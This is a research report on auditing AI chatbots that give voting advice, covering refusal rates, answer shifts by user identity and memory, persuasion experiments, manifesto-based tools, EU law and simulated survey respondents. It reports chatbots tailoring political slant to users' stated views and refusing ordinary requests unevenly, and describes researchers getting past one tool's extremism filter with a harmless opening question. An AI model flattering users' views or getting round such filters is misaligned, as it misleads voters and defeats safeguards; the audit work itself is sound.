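Errors that survive the third condition come from the way the model compares positions or from its own leaning. A tester can tell these causes apart by using invented parties. For example, a moderate party answers +1 to five statements, an extreme party answers +2 to each, and the voter answers +1 to each. The moderate party is closer by city-block distance (0 against 5), but the extreme party has the higher scalar product (10 against 5). The tester then reverses every sign, which moves the voter and both parties to the other side of politics. A model that reasons directionally will choose the extreme party both times, while one that leans left will choose it only when it is on the left.

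A model may identify a real party from its programme even without the name, so the third condition needs reworded statements or invented positions as a check. Adding thirty positions for each of fifteen parties also makes the prompt much longer, which could change the advice for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

The tester can avoid the long prompt by asking the model, in separate sessions, for each party's position on each statement, and then using an ordinary matching formula to compare those positions with the voter's answers. The result is the party the voter should get if the model's answers about the parties were correct. For example, a chatbot might recommend the AfD to a Christian Democrat. If the formula also returns the AfD, the model's facts need correcting. If it returns the CDU/CSU, the model had the facts it needed and made the mistake when using them to choose a party.

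## Testing refusals, wording and personalised answers

An audit that counts only the parties a chatbot names misses voters for whom it names no party, as well as answers that favour one side without recommending it. Jan Zilinsky of the Technical University of Munich measured the first problem in the AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*. He gave 12 models a prompt in which a US voter described her politics in one sentence, then asked whether she should vote for a Democrat or a Republican. He used six descriptions, put the party names in both orders and ran each prompt ten times per model, which produced 1,440 replies.

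The models refused to recommend a party 740 times, or 51% of the time. All 700 recommendations were for the party the voter leaned towards. How often the models made a recommendation depended on how firmly the voter described herself.

| The voter's description of herself | Refused, Democratic side | Refused, Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal (or conservative) | 6% | 11% |
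| Typically, but not always, agrees with the party | 56% | 64% |
| Agrees with the party on the issues but dislikes its methods | 88% | 84% |

Averaged over all models and descriptions, the refusal rates for the two sides were similar, at 50% and 53%. Some individual models had a larger gap. No model recommended the opposing side's party, so each model's refusal rate for each side can be calculated from how often it recommended each party.

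| Model | Refused, Democratic side | Refused, Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 17% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the Democrats ten times and never recommended the Republicans, yet its recommendations were 100% accurate, like those of every other model. It produced most of the gap in refusals between plainly liberal and plainly conservative voters. It refused all 20 requests from the conservatives and at least 10 of the 20 from the liberals. The other 11 models together refused 7 of 220 requests from conservatives and at most 4 of 220 from liberals.

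The gaps are weak evidence about any single model. Zilinsky ran each prompt ten times with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero, so the ten answers were nearly identical. Each side had only six different prompts, so one prompt changing from an answer to a refusal raises a model's refusal rate for that side by 17 points. The rise in refusals from one version to the next is clearer. The rate went from 38% in GPT-4o to 67% in GPT-5.2, and from 25% to 67% to 92% in three successive versions of Gemini Flash. Companies have since released newer models, which an auditor would have to test separately.

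### Caution or withheld help

When a voter says she typically agrees with the Democrats, they suit her better if there are only two parties and only policy agreement counts. A model that refuses to say so is withholding an easy answer, but one of little value, since it repeats what she has just written. A refusal would be a greater loss to someone who lists her views without knowing which party shares them, but this test had no such voters.

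Refusal is easier to defend for the voter who dislikes her party's methods, because she may want to vote for a different candidate from the same party, stay at home, or punish the party by voting for its rival. Zilinsky's design lists refusal as the expected reply to these voters, but his accuracy figures count the 69 recommendations they received as correct. If refusal was the right reply, 90% of all recommendations were correct instead of 100%. If refusing the other voters also counts as a failure, the models gave the expected reply in 72% of all cases.

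A human adviser would ask her what she dislikes about the methods, but the instructions allowed the models to reply only "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you". Offering a refusal as one of three ready-made replies probably made refusals more common, and the format ruled out conditional answers. The percentages therefore measure how models choose among three fixed options, and are a poor guide to how often a voter would leave the app without help. The reservations in this test also concern a whole party, so it is unclear how models treat a qualified view on one issue, such as support for stricter asylum limits with an exception for families.

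Other results make the refusals harder to explain as simple caution. *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (Zilinsky, 2026) also tested models on voters who could support either party, including one who is "economically conservative, but socially liberal". The models recommended the Democrats to these voters in 42% of replies and the Republicans in 34%, which leaves about 24% for refusals. If both tests used the same instructions, the models refused less than half as often for these voters as for voters who typically agree with one party, although the right answer was much clearer for the second group.

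Phrases such as "not always" and "don't like" may trigger refusals, while a plain statement of two opposing views may not. A tester could check this guess by writing the same views with and without those phrases.

Zilinsky's last group of voters rejected both parties, for example by calling them equally bad. Their descriptions contained nothing that favoured either side, so a fair adviser would refuse or split its recommendations evenly. The models recommended the Democrats in 27.9% of replies and the Republicans in 15.1%. Of the eight models with a statistically significant lean, six leaned Democratic, while those from xAI and DeepSeek leaned Republican.

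The case for answering more often is that refusals may mostly affect the voters with the fewest other sources of advice. According to Tech Policy Press, a chatbot, unlike a voting advice application, can adapt to how much each user knows. But people who know little about politics may also be the least able to state their views firmly, which would make them the most likely to be refused. Neither of Zilinsky's tests used real voters, so they can't show whether this happens.

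A chatbot that declines to recommend a party can still help a voter by setting out where the candidates stand on the issues the voter raised. Auditors should therefore record what each refusal contains, because a bare "I cannot assist you" gives the voter none of this information.

### Pressed for an answer

Models often answer a question they first refused when the user asks again. Claude at first declined to discuss the Los Angeles voter's ballot, but it eventually advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

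For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers asked assistants from six developers about Catalan independence, then pressed them twice for an answer, in 50 conversations for each type of user. DeepSeek's assistant answered 19% of the time at first, 95% after the first push and 97% after the second, so an audit of first replies alone would have classed it as cautious.

Its answers also shifted toward the user's stated position. On a scale from opposing independence (low) to supporting it (high), they averaged 1.7 for users who called themselves strongly unionist, 4.0 for undecided users and 9.8 for strong supporters of independence. Another assistant answered 56% of the questions from strongly unionist users, 7% of those from undecided users and 5% of those from strong supporters of independence.

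One measure in that audit scores every refusal as 5 and averages it with the real answers, which can hide refusals. An assistant that answers 9 half the time and refuses the other half averages 7, the same as one that always answers 7, although users would immediately notice the difference.

Refusals also depend on the topic. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which added short biographies of the user to political questions, Llama models refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, health care or gun control. They refused the same question more often when the biography suggested the user was conservative. The researchers recorded these refusals before rerunning the prompts. Testers who rerun refused prompts to get a complete set of answers lose this evidence of unequal treatment unless they count the refusals first.

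A chatbot can also treat the two candidates unequally, regardless of who is asking. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about the good and bad effects of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused 36% of the questions about the harm done by Biden's policies, but 17% of those about Trump's. For questions about benefits, they refused 16% for Biden and 21% for Trump. A voter who asked about both candidates' weaknesses could therefore get an answer about Trump and a refusal about Biden. The software that detected refusals flagged replies about Trump more readily, so the researchers replaced both names with letters before using it.

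### Identity cues in the 2024 election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of wording, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front or "Explain your reasoning" at the end. They sent most of these to 12 models every day from July to November 2024.

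To compare the replies, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between lists. All the models they analysed responded to identity cues, Gemini most strongly, then Claude, then GPT. The distance measures how much two replies differ, but not whether the reply to a Democrat favoured the Democrats, because a change of topic or length could produce the same distance.

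Daily testing showed that replies shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, even in models with no web access and a temperature of zero. The October shift coincided with an update to GPT-4o. The researchers found no clear cause for the September shifts, which affected several Claude and GPT models. An audit therefore describes a chatbot on the day of the test, so its report should give the date as well as the model's name.

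MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that when the models were asked which candidate best fitted a trait, replies such as "other" or "unsure" often made up more than 40% of answers. Words such as "ethical", "weak" and "incompetent" were especially likely to produce these replies.

Cen and colleagues used the API because, at the time, they couldn't easily stop the chatbot apps from drawing on earlier conversations. Their data therefore exclude personalisation and provide no evidence of its effects.

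### How much ChatGPT's memory changes

The Algorithms+Elections Project compared the answers 160 users received with memory on and off from 31 October to 3 November 2026. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the questions for them, such as "I care most about my cost of living" followed by a request for advice on the Senate race.

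Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Each judge received the four answers given to a user for a question, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory. Any bias a judge has towards one party should be similar with memory on and off, so most of it cancels out when the two are compared. However, an answer that used memory may refer to the user's known views, and a judge may wrongly score that reference as support.

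By the project's conversion, 0.12 standard deviations is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so the shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party is about 0.08 points. The shift would be this large if one answer in twelve moved a single point towards that party and the rest stayed the same. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer with memory on favours the user's party more than a random answer with memory off in about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

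The average might still hide a few large shifts. It would also be 0.08 points if one answer in 36 moved from neutral to the end of the scale and the rest stayed the same. The project gives two examples of large differences. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. But ChatGPT's answers vary between runs anyway, so two chosen examples can't show what memory caused. Comparing the full spread of the shifts with the spread between runs at the same setting would show whether memory caused large shifts.

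Two of the 576 answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. This is not evidence that memory had an effect, because both would have come with memory on about one time in four by chance.

The true effect of personalisation could be larger than 0.10. The project notes that even with memory off, models can often see the user's name, rough location and some data on how they use the service. The test questions also didn't mention a party, and users who reveal their own in the conversation may get a bigger shift, as earlier tests with named politicians and stated party loyalties suggest.

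Whether a shift is a fault depends on the question. Voting advice should change when a chatbot has more information about the voter's views, because the task is to match them. But a factual question, such as what happened at a Trump rally, should get the same account whether a Democrat or a Republican asks it. The project found that memory changed the slant most for questions about the news.

### Whether conversations change votes

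Potter and colleagues also ran an experiment with 935 registered US voters while Biden was still Trump's opponent. They assigned 695 of them to discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Nobody told the models to persuade participants, but their messages favoured Biden whichever candidate the participant supported. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the discussion.

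Biden's lead among these participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This is the figure most often quoted, but it exaggerates the change because the researchers counted anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. His average share of the points rose only from 50.8 to 52.4. The other 240 participants wrote down their political thoughts without talking to a model. Relative to this group, the conversations added 1.5 to 2.3 points for Biden, depending on the model. This is the better estimate, though it measures opinions right after the chat, not on election day.

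In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues told chatbots to argue for a candidate. Short conversations moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the United States, pro-Trump chatbots won over some Harris supporters, and pro-Harris chatbots won over some Trump supporters. A companion paper found that the most persuasive chatbots supplied the most information and the most misinformation. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the effect could be different in a real campaign.

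Two studies closer to everyday use found much smaller effects. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to argue for a universal basic income and let people use it for eight weeks. Participants' views hardly changed. Those whose earlier chats offered more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but were no more persuaded. The researchers suggest that a brief mention during a chat about something else persuades people far less than a long political discussion.

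The second study tested a voting advice application built as a chatbot, which explained the parties' positions. Macdonald (2026) quotes its developer, Sevi, as finding "little effect on party preference or voting intention", although the chatbot taught users about politics.

A person who asks a chatbot how to vote differs somewhat from the people in both of these situations. She raises the subject herself and wants an answer, which should make her easier to influence than someone who hears about basic income while planning a meal, but the chatbot has no instruction to persuade her. Sevi's tool comes closest to her case, but it was designed to explain party positions accurately, so it can't show what happens when the advice is wrong.

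### Why persuasion is a poor measure of harm

These experiments measure how much a conversation changes support for a candidate or policy. But biased advice harms a voter when it leads her to choose a party that fits her views less well than the one she would have chosen alone. A conversation can change her vote to a party that fits her views better, or it can confirm a poor choice without changing her vote.

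Rough arithmetic with figures from earlier sections shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 voters ask a chatbot for a recommendation, in line with Pew's survey. In the German audit, Gemini disagreed with the formula for 32% of respondents, or about ten of the 30. But its advice would have reduced congruence for only about 12%, or roughly four, because many people had already voted for a party that fitted them poorly. If one in ten follows the advice, fewer than one voter in 1,000 ends up worse off. This is not a forecast, because the one-in-ten figure is invented and the others come from two countries. But it shows that a persuasion effect provides at most one of the numbers needed, which is how often people follow the advice.

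Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average effect on votes. Refusals don't appear in such an average, even when the voter needed help and didn't get it.

To measure harm directly, researchers could randomly assign voters to receive a chatbot's recommendation, a result from a published matching rule, or no advice, then compare how closely their votes in the election matched their views. They would need a large sample, since few people may follow any advice, and separate results for moderates and for voters with mixed views. They should also keep voters in the chatbot group even if it refused to advise them, because dropping them could make a chatbot that answers only easy cases look better than the other two options.

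## Building a voting adviser that uses a language model

Anyone who builds a voting adviser around a language model has to decide how much the model should do. The model can send voters to a voting advice application, explain the application's statements, look up the parties' positions, or choose a party for the voter.

| Design | Errors it removes | Errors it keeps | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
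| Refuse and refer | The chatbot's own matching errors | Effects of the application's statements, party placements and rule | No advice for voters who ignore the link |
| Explain, while a formula matches | Random and name-based errors in the ranking | The same effects of the application's design | Slanted explanations, misread free-text answers |
| Answer from party programmes | Reliance on old training text and chance web pages | Mistakes in reading and comparing positions | Positions inferred from passages that don't state them |
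| Let the model match | The limits of a fixed list of statements | Every error that audits found in chatbots | A ranking that looks calculated but follows no rule |

### Refusing and referring

The Dutch data protection authority wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots already decline to help with improvised weapons and should treat voting advice the same way. But a voter, unlike someone who wants a weapon, should still get help, because they have to choose a party. Referring them to a voting advice application therefore matters at least as much as refusing, and the referral fails when no application covers the election, as often happens in local contests. A builder should also check that the chatbot refuses supporters of every party equally often and keeps refusing when a user asks again.

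### Explaining statements while a formula matches

A model that only explains the statements can't favour a party once the user has answered, because the formula ranks the parties. The explanations address a weakness of questionnaires. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand 10 of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements click at random.

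If a voter agrees with a party on every statement but answers ten of them at random, and the party takes a side on all ten, the Wahl-O-Mat's rule gives her half a point on average for each random answer. Her match with the party then falls from 100% to about 87%, which is enough to put a similar party first.

The explanation can also slant a user's answers. If it mentions that a wealth tax may drive rich people abroad but leaves out the revenue the tax would raise, some users will change their answer and the formula will rank the parties accordingly. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a Dutch chatbot that avoids much of this risk because researchers write its limited set of answers in advance, though it can't answer questions they didn't foresee. Earlier studies cited in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) found that scripted explanations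 of this kind can increase political knowledge, especially among less politically sophisticated users.

Some builders will also want the model to turn free text into answers. If a user wants stricter asylum limits "but not for families with children", the model has to choose agree, neutral or disagree, and that choice affects the ranking. The software should ask the user to confirm the proposed answer before the formula uses it.

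### Answering from party programmes

Software can split party manifestos into passages, find those most relevant to a question and add them to the model's prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Wahl.Chat, launched before the German federal election of February 2025, works this way and also searches the web. Co-founder Michel Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that Wahl.Chat tells users when it finds no answer in a party's manifesto.

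In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Ina Dormuth and her co-authors tested Wahl.Chat and a similar tool, WAHLWEISE, in the weeks before that election. They asked each tool where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and compared the replies with the parties' own answers. They asked each question in two ways, first whether the party was neutral, in favour or against, and then whether it agreed or not, which gave 380 replies per tool.

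Wahl.Chat's replies differed from the party's own answer in 25% of cases. In most of these, either the tool or the party was neutral and the other took a side. In 21 replies, or 5.5% of all cases, Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's position. For example, the liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from passages about climate-friendly heating that the party might disagree. Schimpf says it should have told the user that the manifesto gave no answer.

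If a matching formula used Wahl.Chat's version of the parties' positions, a voter who copied a party's answers would have an average match of about 85% with that party instead of 100%. A voter who clicked at random on ten statements would lose about as much. But unlike random clicks, a misread programme affects every user in the same direction.

WAHLWEISE did much worse, with 54% of its replies differing from the parties' answers. When the question changed from the first wording to the second, the replies for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement changed from "agrees" or "neutral" to "disagrees", and none changed the other way. The tool apparently treated a lack of evidence as neutrality when the question offered that option, and as disagreement when it didn't. It cast doubt on whether the Social Democrats, who led the government at the time, supported further military aid to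 Ukraine, although their programme stated that they did.

The 25% and 54% figures overstate the errors somewhat, because the parties answered the Wahl-O-Mat directly and their programmes don't cover every statement. The researchers counted WAHLWEISE's replies as neutral when it found no clear position, lacked context or refused. A correct reply that the programme didn't cover a statement therefore counted as a mistake whenever the party had taken a side. Replies that were the opposite of the party's own answer are better evidence of a fault.

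The three language models the researchers also tested leaned left in their own answers, agreeing on average 79% with the Greens, 47% with the Christian Democrats and 28% with the AfD. However, Wahl.Chat's replies about the parties' positions differed most often from the Greens' answers (32%) and least often from the AfD's (21%). With 76 replies per party, that gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a left-leaning model misstates right-wing parties' positions most often.

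WAHLWEISE also had a filter for sensitive terms, which blocked the Wahl-O-Mat's statement on abortion for every party. The filter blocked 43 of 54 terms related to extremism. The researchers got past all 43 blocks by first asking a harmless question about education and then asking which party best represented the term's values. For one banned far-right group, the tool named the FDP and justified this by describing both as liberal and cosmopolitan.

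Both tools ran on models that are now several generations old, and some of the results, especially Wahl.Chat's, changed within days. The error rates are out of date, but a builder can still guard against the causes. If a party has published its own answer to a statement, the tool should use that answer. If it hasn't, the model should have to quote a passage from the party's programme that states the position, or say that the programme doesn't give one if it can't find such a passage.

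### Letting the model choose the party

In the week before the 2024 European election, Zhu and colleagues had 331 people in Germany use a chatbot that itself matched them with parties. It ran on GPT-4o, which was given written instructions but no party programmes. Users could first ask anything about the election. They then picked parties and topics and responded to ten statements in their own words, and the model ranked the parties they had picked.

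Users liked the adviser, giving it a median usability score of 84 out of 100. The median user rated their gain in political understanding at 5 out of 7. People without a university degree had about twice the odds of reporting a higher gain as those with a master's degree or more. But the study had no comparison group and didn't check whether the rankings were right, so the adviser may have recommended the wrong party even to users who felt well informed. One interviewee admitted accepting the recommendations at face value until the researchers mentioned possible errors.

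Users further to the right were more likely to see bias. The odds rose by a factor of 1.32 for each point on an 11-point left-right scale, so they were about four times as high for someone five points further right. This may reflect a real slant or a general distrust of chatbots, and the study can't separate the two. Sevi's later test of a voting advice chatbot, which measured knowledge and party preference, doesn't show whether a match is correct either.

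Open-ended advice lets users raise issues that no list of 30 or 40 statements covers. The participants used this freedom, and over half of their 555 opening questions concerned a particular party or topic. Conversation may also help people who are put off by questionnaires. In the German audit, the potential gains in congruence from Gemini's advice were largest for the least interested voters.

It is less clear that a chatbot would reach such people. Zhu's participants were paid volunteers, and 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. Only 39% answered all ten statements, so even when a chatbot presents the list, many people lose interest. One interviewee also pointed out that uninformed users may not know what to ask.

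The main objection is that nobody can recalculate the result without a published rule. The user can't tell whether she would have been matched with a different party if she had mentioned pensions before immigration. The model may also agree with her too readily. Some participants worried that the chatbot just repeated their opinions.

A builder can let users name their own issues without letting the model rank the parties. The model finds the closest statements in a large bank that the parties have already answered, users confirm their answers, and a fixed formula ranks the parties. Anyone can then recalculate the ranking from those answers. But the model still chooses the statements, and the Flemish experiment showed that this choice strongly affects the advice. The tool should therefore save the list of statements it used and offer a second result from a standard set.

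### A release test

Before release, a builder can test the adviser with a few thousand automated conversations. The numbers here are for an example with eight parties that have answered 38 statements.

If the model reports party positions, the builder should test those first by asking for each party's position on every statement in two wordings, which takes 608 questions. The builder should list opposite, wrongly neutral and missing answers separately because they need different fixes.

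The next step is to create voters.

- **Party copies.** For each party, draw 80 random selections of 30 statements, copy the party's answers and write them in everyday language. Any two selections share at least 22 statements, so varying the wording matters.
- **Survey voters.** Take 100 moderate voters and 100 mixed-view voters from a real survey.

As in an audit, the builder keeps a survey voter only if several matching rules agree, or if no party shares most of the voter's views. In the second case the right answer is "no clear match", and the adviser must be able to give it.

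The builder then runs each of the 840 profiles through three new conversations, two with the statements in the same order and one with the order reversed. Comparing the two identical runs measures random variation. If they produce the same party for 92% of profiles, but reversing the order produces the same party for only 80%, the order accounts for about 12 points of disagreement. If the prompt lists the parties, the builder should shuffle that list as well.

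The results belong in a table with a row for each party and a column for each kind of voter. This invented example has only three parties. Each cell gives the number of recommendations the party should have received, followed by the number it received.

| Recommendation | Party copies | Moderate voters | Mixed-view voters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | 80 / 82 | 15 / 30 | 30 / 28 | 125 / 140 |
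| Centrist party | 80 / 75 | 70 / 38 | 0 / 41 | 150 / 154 |
| Right-wing party | 80 / 81 | 15 / 28 | 30 / 27 | 125 / 136 |
| No clear match | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 40 / 4 | 40 / 10 |

The adviser recommends the centrist party to almost exactly the right number of voters, and it does well enough on party copies that it would have passed a test that used only those. Yet it fails to recommend the centrist party to at least 32 of the 70 moderates who belong with it, and recommends it to 41 mixed-view voters for whom it is wrong.

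The builder should set the pass marks before seeing the results, and allow for chance. Suppose the adviser recognises each of eight parties 90% of the time. In a test with 80 independent profiles per party, the highest and lowest party scores will still differ by nine or ten points on average. A rule that fails any tool with a ten-point gap would therefore reject many fair tools.

Automated tests usually bypass the public interface, so testers should also enter a few dozen profiles by hand. They should include some profiles with qualified views, and in some conversations they should press the chatbot after it refuses to answer. They have to repeat the whole test whenever the underlying model changes.

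### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, show that the system works accurately and provide for human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, list AI-based voting advice applications as an example. The classification applies whether or not the tool changes anyone's vote, and whether a party, a newspaper or a campaign group runs it.

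A static questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system under the draft, so a traditional application such as StemWijzer should fall outside the Act. Adding a language model could bring it under the Act, because the European Commission wants to judge connected components as a whole so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. A model that explains statements or interprets answers affects the match, so the combined tool would probably be high-risk even though a formula does the ranking. Explanations written in advance carry less legal risk, because a chatbot that only displays them may not be an AI system. Models of voting behaviour built for academic research are outside the high-risk category.

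How the draft applies to general chatbots is disputed. According to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European Partnership for Democracy, a group that campaigns on election integrity, the draft requires a system to be aimed at electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". That favours companies whose chatbots do many other things. But the draft exempts general-purpose systems only if they have sufficient safeguards, such as a clear refusal to give voting advice or a restriction to neutral facts about the election. The group infers that a chatbot without safeguards could count as a voting advice tool, and wants the final text to make this explicit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), also points to general-purpose systems that don't clearly exclude high-risk uses.

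The stricter reading seems more convincing for a chatbot that readily names a party when asked, since its provider knows about this use and could prevent it. A tool that summarises party programmes without recommending anyone is a harder case. The exemption covers objective information on parties, but the draft's example is a link to their official websites, which is much less likely to introduce errors than a summary written by a model.

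This could still change, because the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026 and they won't bind the courts. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for this category as 2 December 2027.

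The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. According to the European Commission, an AI system built into such a service has to meet these duties as well as those of the AI Act. A small independent voting adviser is below the threshold.

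Campaign groups can also enforce this law by suing large platforms directly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how one such group, Bits of Freedom, took Meta to a Dutch court, though the case wasn't about chatbots. The judge ordered Meta to let users choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and to make that choice lasting and easy to find.

### What AI companies promise

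Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in February 2026 that chatbot companies say they take measures to stop their products from giving voting advice, but that these measures often fail. Anthropic's paired-prompt tests measure the neutrality of a model's own answers, not whether the model matches voters to the right party.

More recent behaviour is mixed. Shortly before the US midterms, ChatGPT hardly ever made an outright recommendation, but Claude made one when the voter in Los Angeles persisted. If EU regulators accept refusal as a safeguard, they will have to decide how many times a chatbot must refuse the same voter. A builder who relies on the exemption should measure refusals after several follow-up requests and in every language the tool supports.

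## Generating simulated voters and measuring how well they match real ones

Researchers who simulate voters usually take their personas from a survey of real voters. They can then compare the simulated answers with the ones the real voters gave.

### From a survey record to a simulated respondent

A prompt for Ria could look like this:

> It is 2026. You are a 46-year-old woman and work as a nurse. You live in a large city and have a college degree. Should the government raise taxes on large fortunes? 1: Yes. 2: No. Reply with the number only.

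This persona leaves out her political views, so the model has to infer them from what it has learned about nurses, cities and education. Many researchers make this easier by adding the person's party or ideology. They write some personas in the second person ("you"), some in the first person ("I") and some as an imitation of an interview. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) assigned these three formats at random in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, so that no single format could determine their results.

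The researcher also decides how many questions to ask at once. If each question goes into a new conversation, the model can't see its earlier answers. Two simulated nurses with the same persona are then interchangeable, and only the persona links each nurse's answers to different questions. Alternatively, the prompt can include the simulated respondent's earlier answers or the whole questionnaire.

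Asking the model a few questions at a time is much more common than asking everything at once. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found the first method in 66 of 75 preprints and the second in 17, with eight using both. It then compared the two by having GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics for each of 2,012 people in a Singaporean survey, 30 times per person with each method. Asking everything at once took 3 seconds per questionnaire instead of 20 and cost half as much, and the answers matched the real ones at least as well. With both methods, the average answers were moderately accurate, but the simulated people disagreed with one another too little and combined their opinions in unrealistic ways.

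Repeating the questionnaire for each persona reduces random error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, a study of musical taste, drew 15 or 30 sets of answers per person from each of three models. The repeats add no new kinds of people, so 30 runs of 1,000 personas are not a survey of 30,000. To combine the answers, the researcher calculates a weighted share for each option:

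share = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of runs in which persona i chose the option, and wᵢ is the survey weight of the real respondent behind the persona. If a persona answers "yes" in 24 of 30 runs, sᵢ is 0.8. If the survey reached only half as many young people as it should have, each young persona gets double weight.

This procedure treats every run as a fresh draw from the opinions of people who fit the persona. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat a single answer instead. The same models can describe the distribution quite well, and asking for the percentages in one call more than halved the error compared with adding up the personas' answers. A model may therefore estimate correctly that 70% of nurses support a wealth tax and still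 answer "yes" for every simulated nurse.

A described distribution works well for someone who needs only the percentages for one question. But it contains no respondents, so it can't show how many people hold Ria's combination of views. A researcher could ask for the share of people with each combination instead, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

### How much the settings matter

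Reversing the order of the answer options can change a model's answers a lot. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that it moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In human surveys the effect is usually modest. The model they tested was very small, and larger ones may be less sensitive. The researchers reversed the options in half of the runs to balance the effect. This corrects the average, but the change in order can also spread the answers in a way that looks like disagreement between people.

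Question order also affects simulated answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini answered 36 questions for 1,141 personas, first in a fixed order and then in a random order for each persona. Randomizing the order raised the averages on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points. For some questions, the shift was as large as the panel's main error against the real survey.

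*QSTN* (2025), a software tool for running questionnaires on language models, automates such checks. It can shuffle questions, reverse options, and remove "don't know" or the middle option. Anyone who simulates moderate voters should test the effect of removing the middle option, because this forces moderates to pick a side.

Giving a model a more detailed persona doesn't reliably make its answers closer to those of real people. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. Personas with several attributes did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. The match hardly changed on most questions, and much of the decline came from a few questions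 and some underrepresented groups.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires under 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail, and number of questions per prompt. The combinations differed widely in how well they ranked the people, reproduced the answer distributions, and recovered the correlation between the questionnaires. Combinations that did well on one measure often did poorly on another.

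A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one can make a poor method look good. To prevent this, she can fix the settings before seeing the real voters' answers, or choose them using half of the questions and report the results on the other half.

### The first tests on American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 contained many biases that matched different groups of people, and that a persona could bring out the right one. At the time, most researchers treated bias in a language model as a single fault to remove.

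Argyle and colleagues used the term algorithmic fidelity for how accurately a model reflects the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in human groups. A model meets their four criteria if people can't tell its texts from human ones, readers can infer the persona from its answers, the answers follow naturally from the prompt, and the answers show the same links between views, demographics and behaviour as human data. They set no pass mark for any of these criteria.

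The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model's answers without a persona can't stand for the electorate. Argyle and colleagues dealt with this by taking their personas from real surveys:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | persona) × P(persona)

The survey determines how common each persona is, and the model estimates how those people vote. This corrects the mix of people, but not any errors the model makes about how a particular group, such as nurses, votes.

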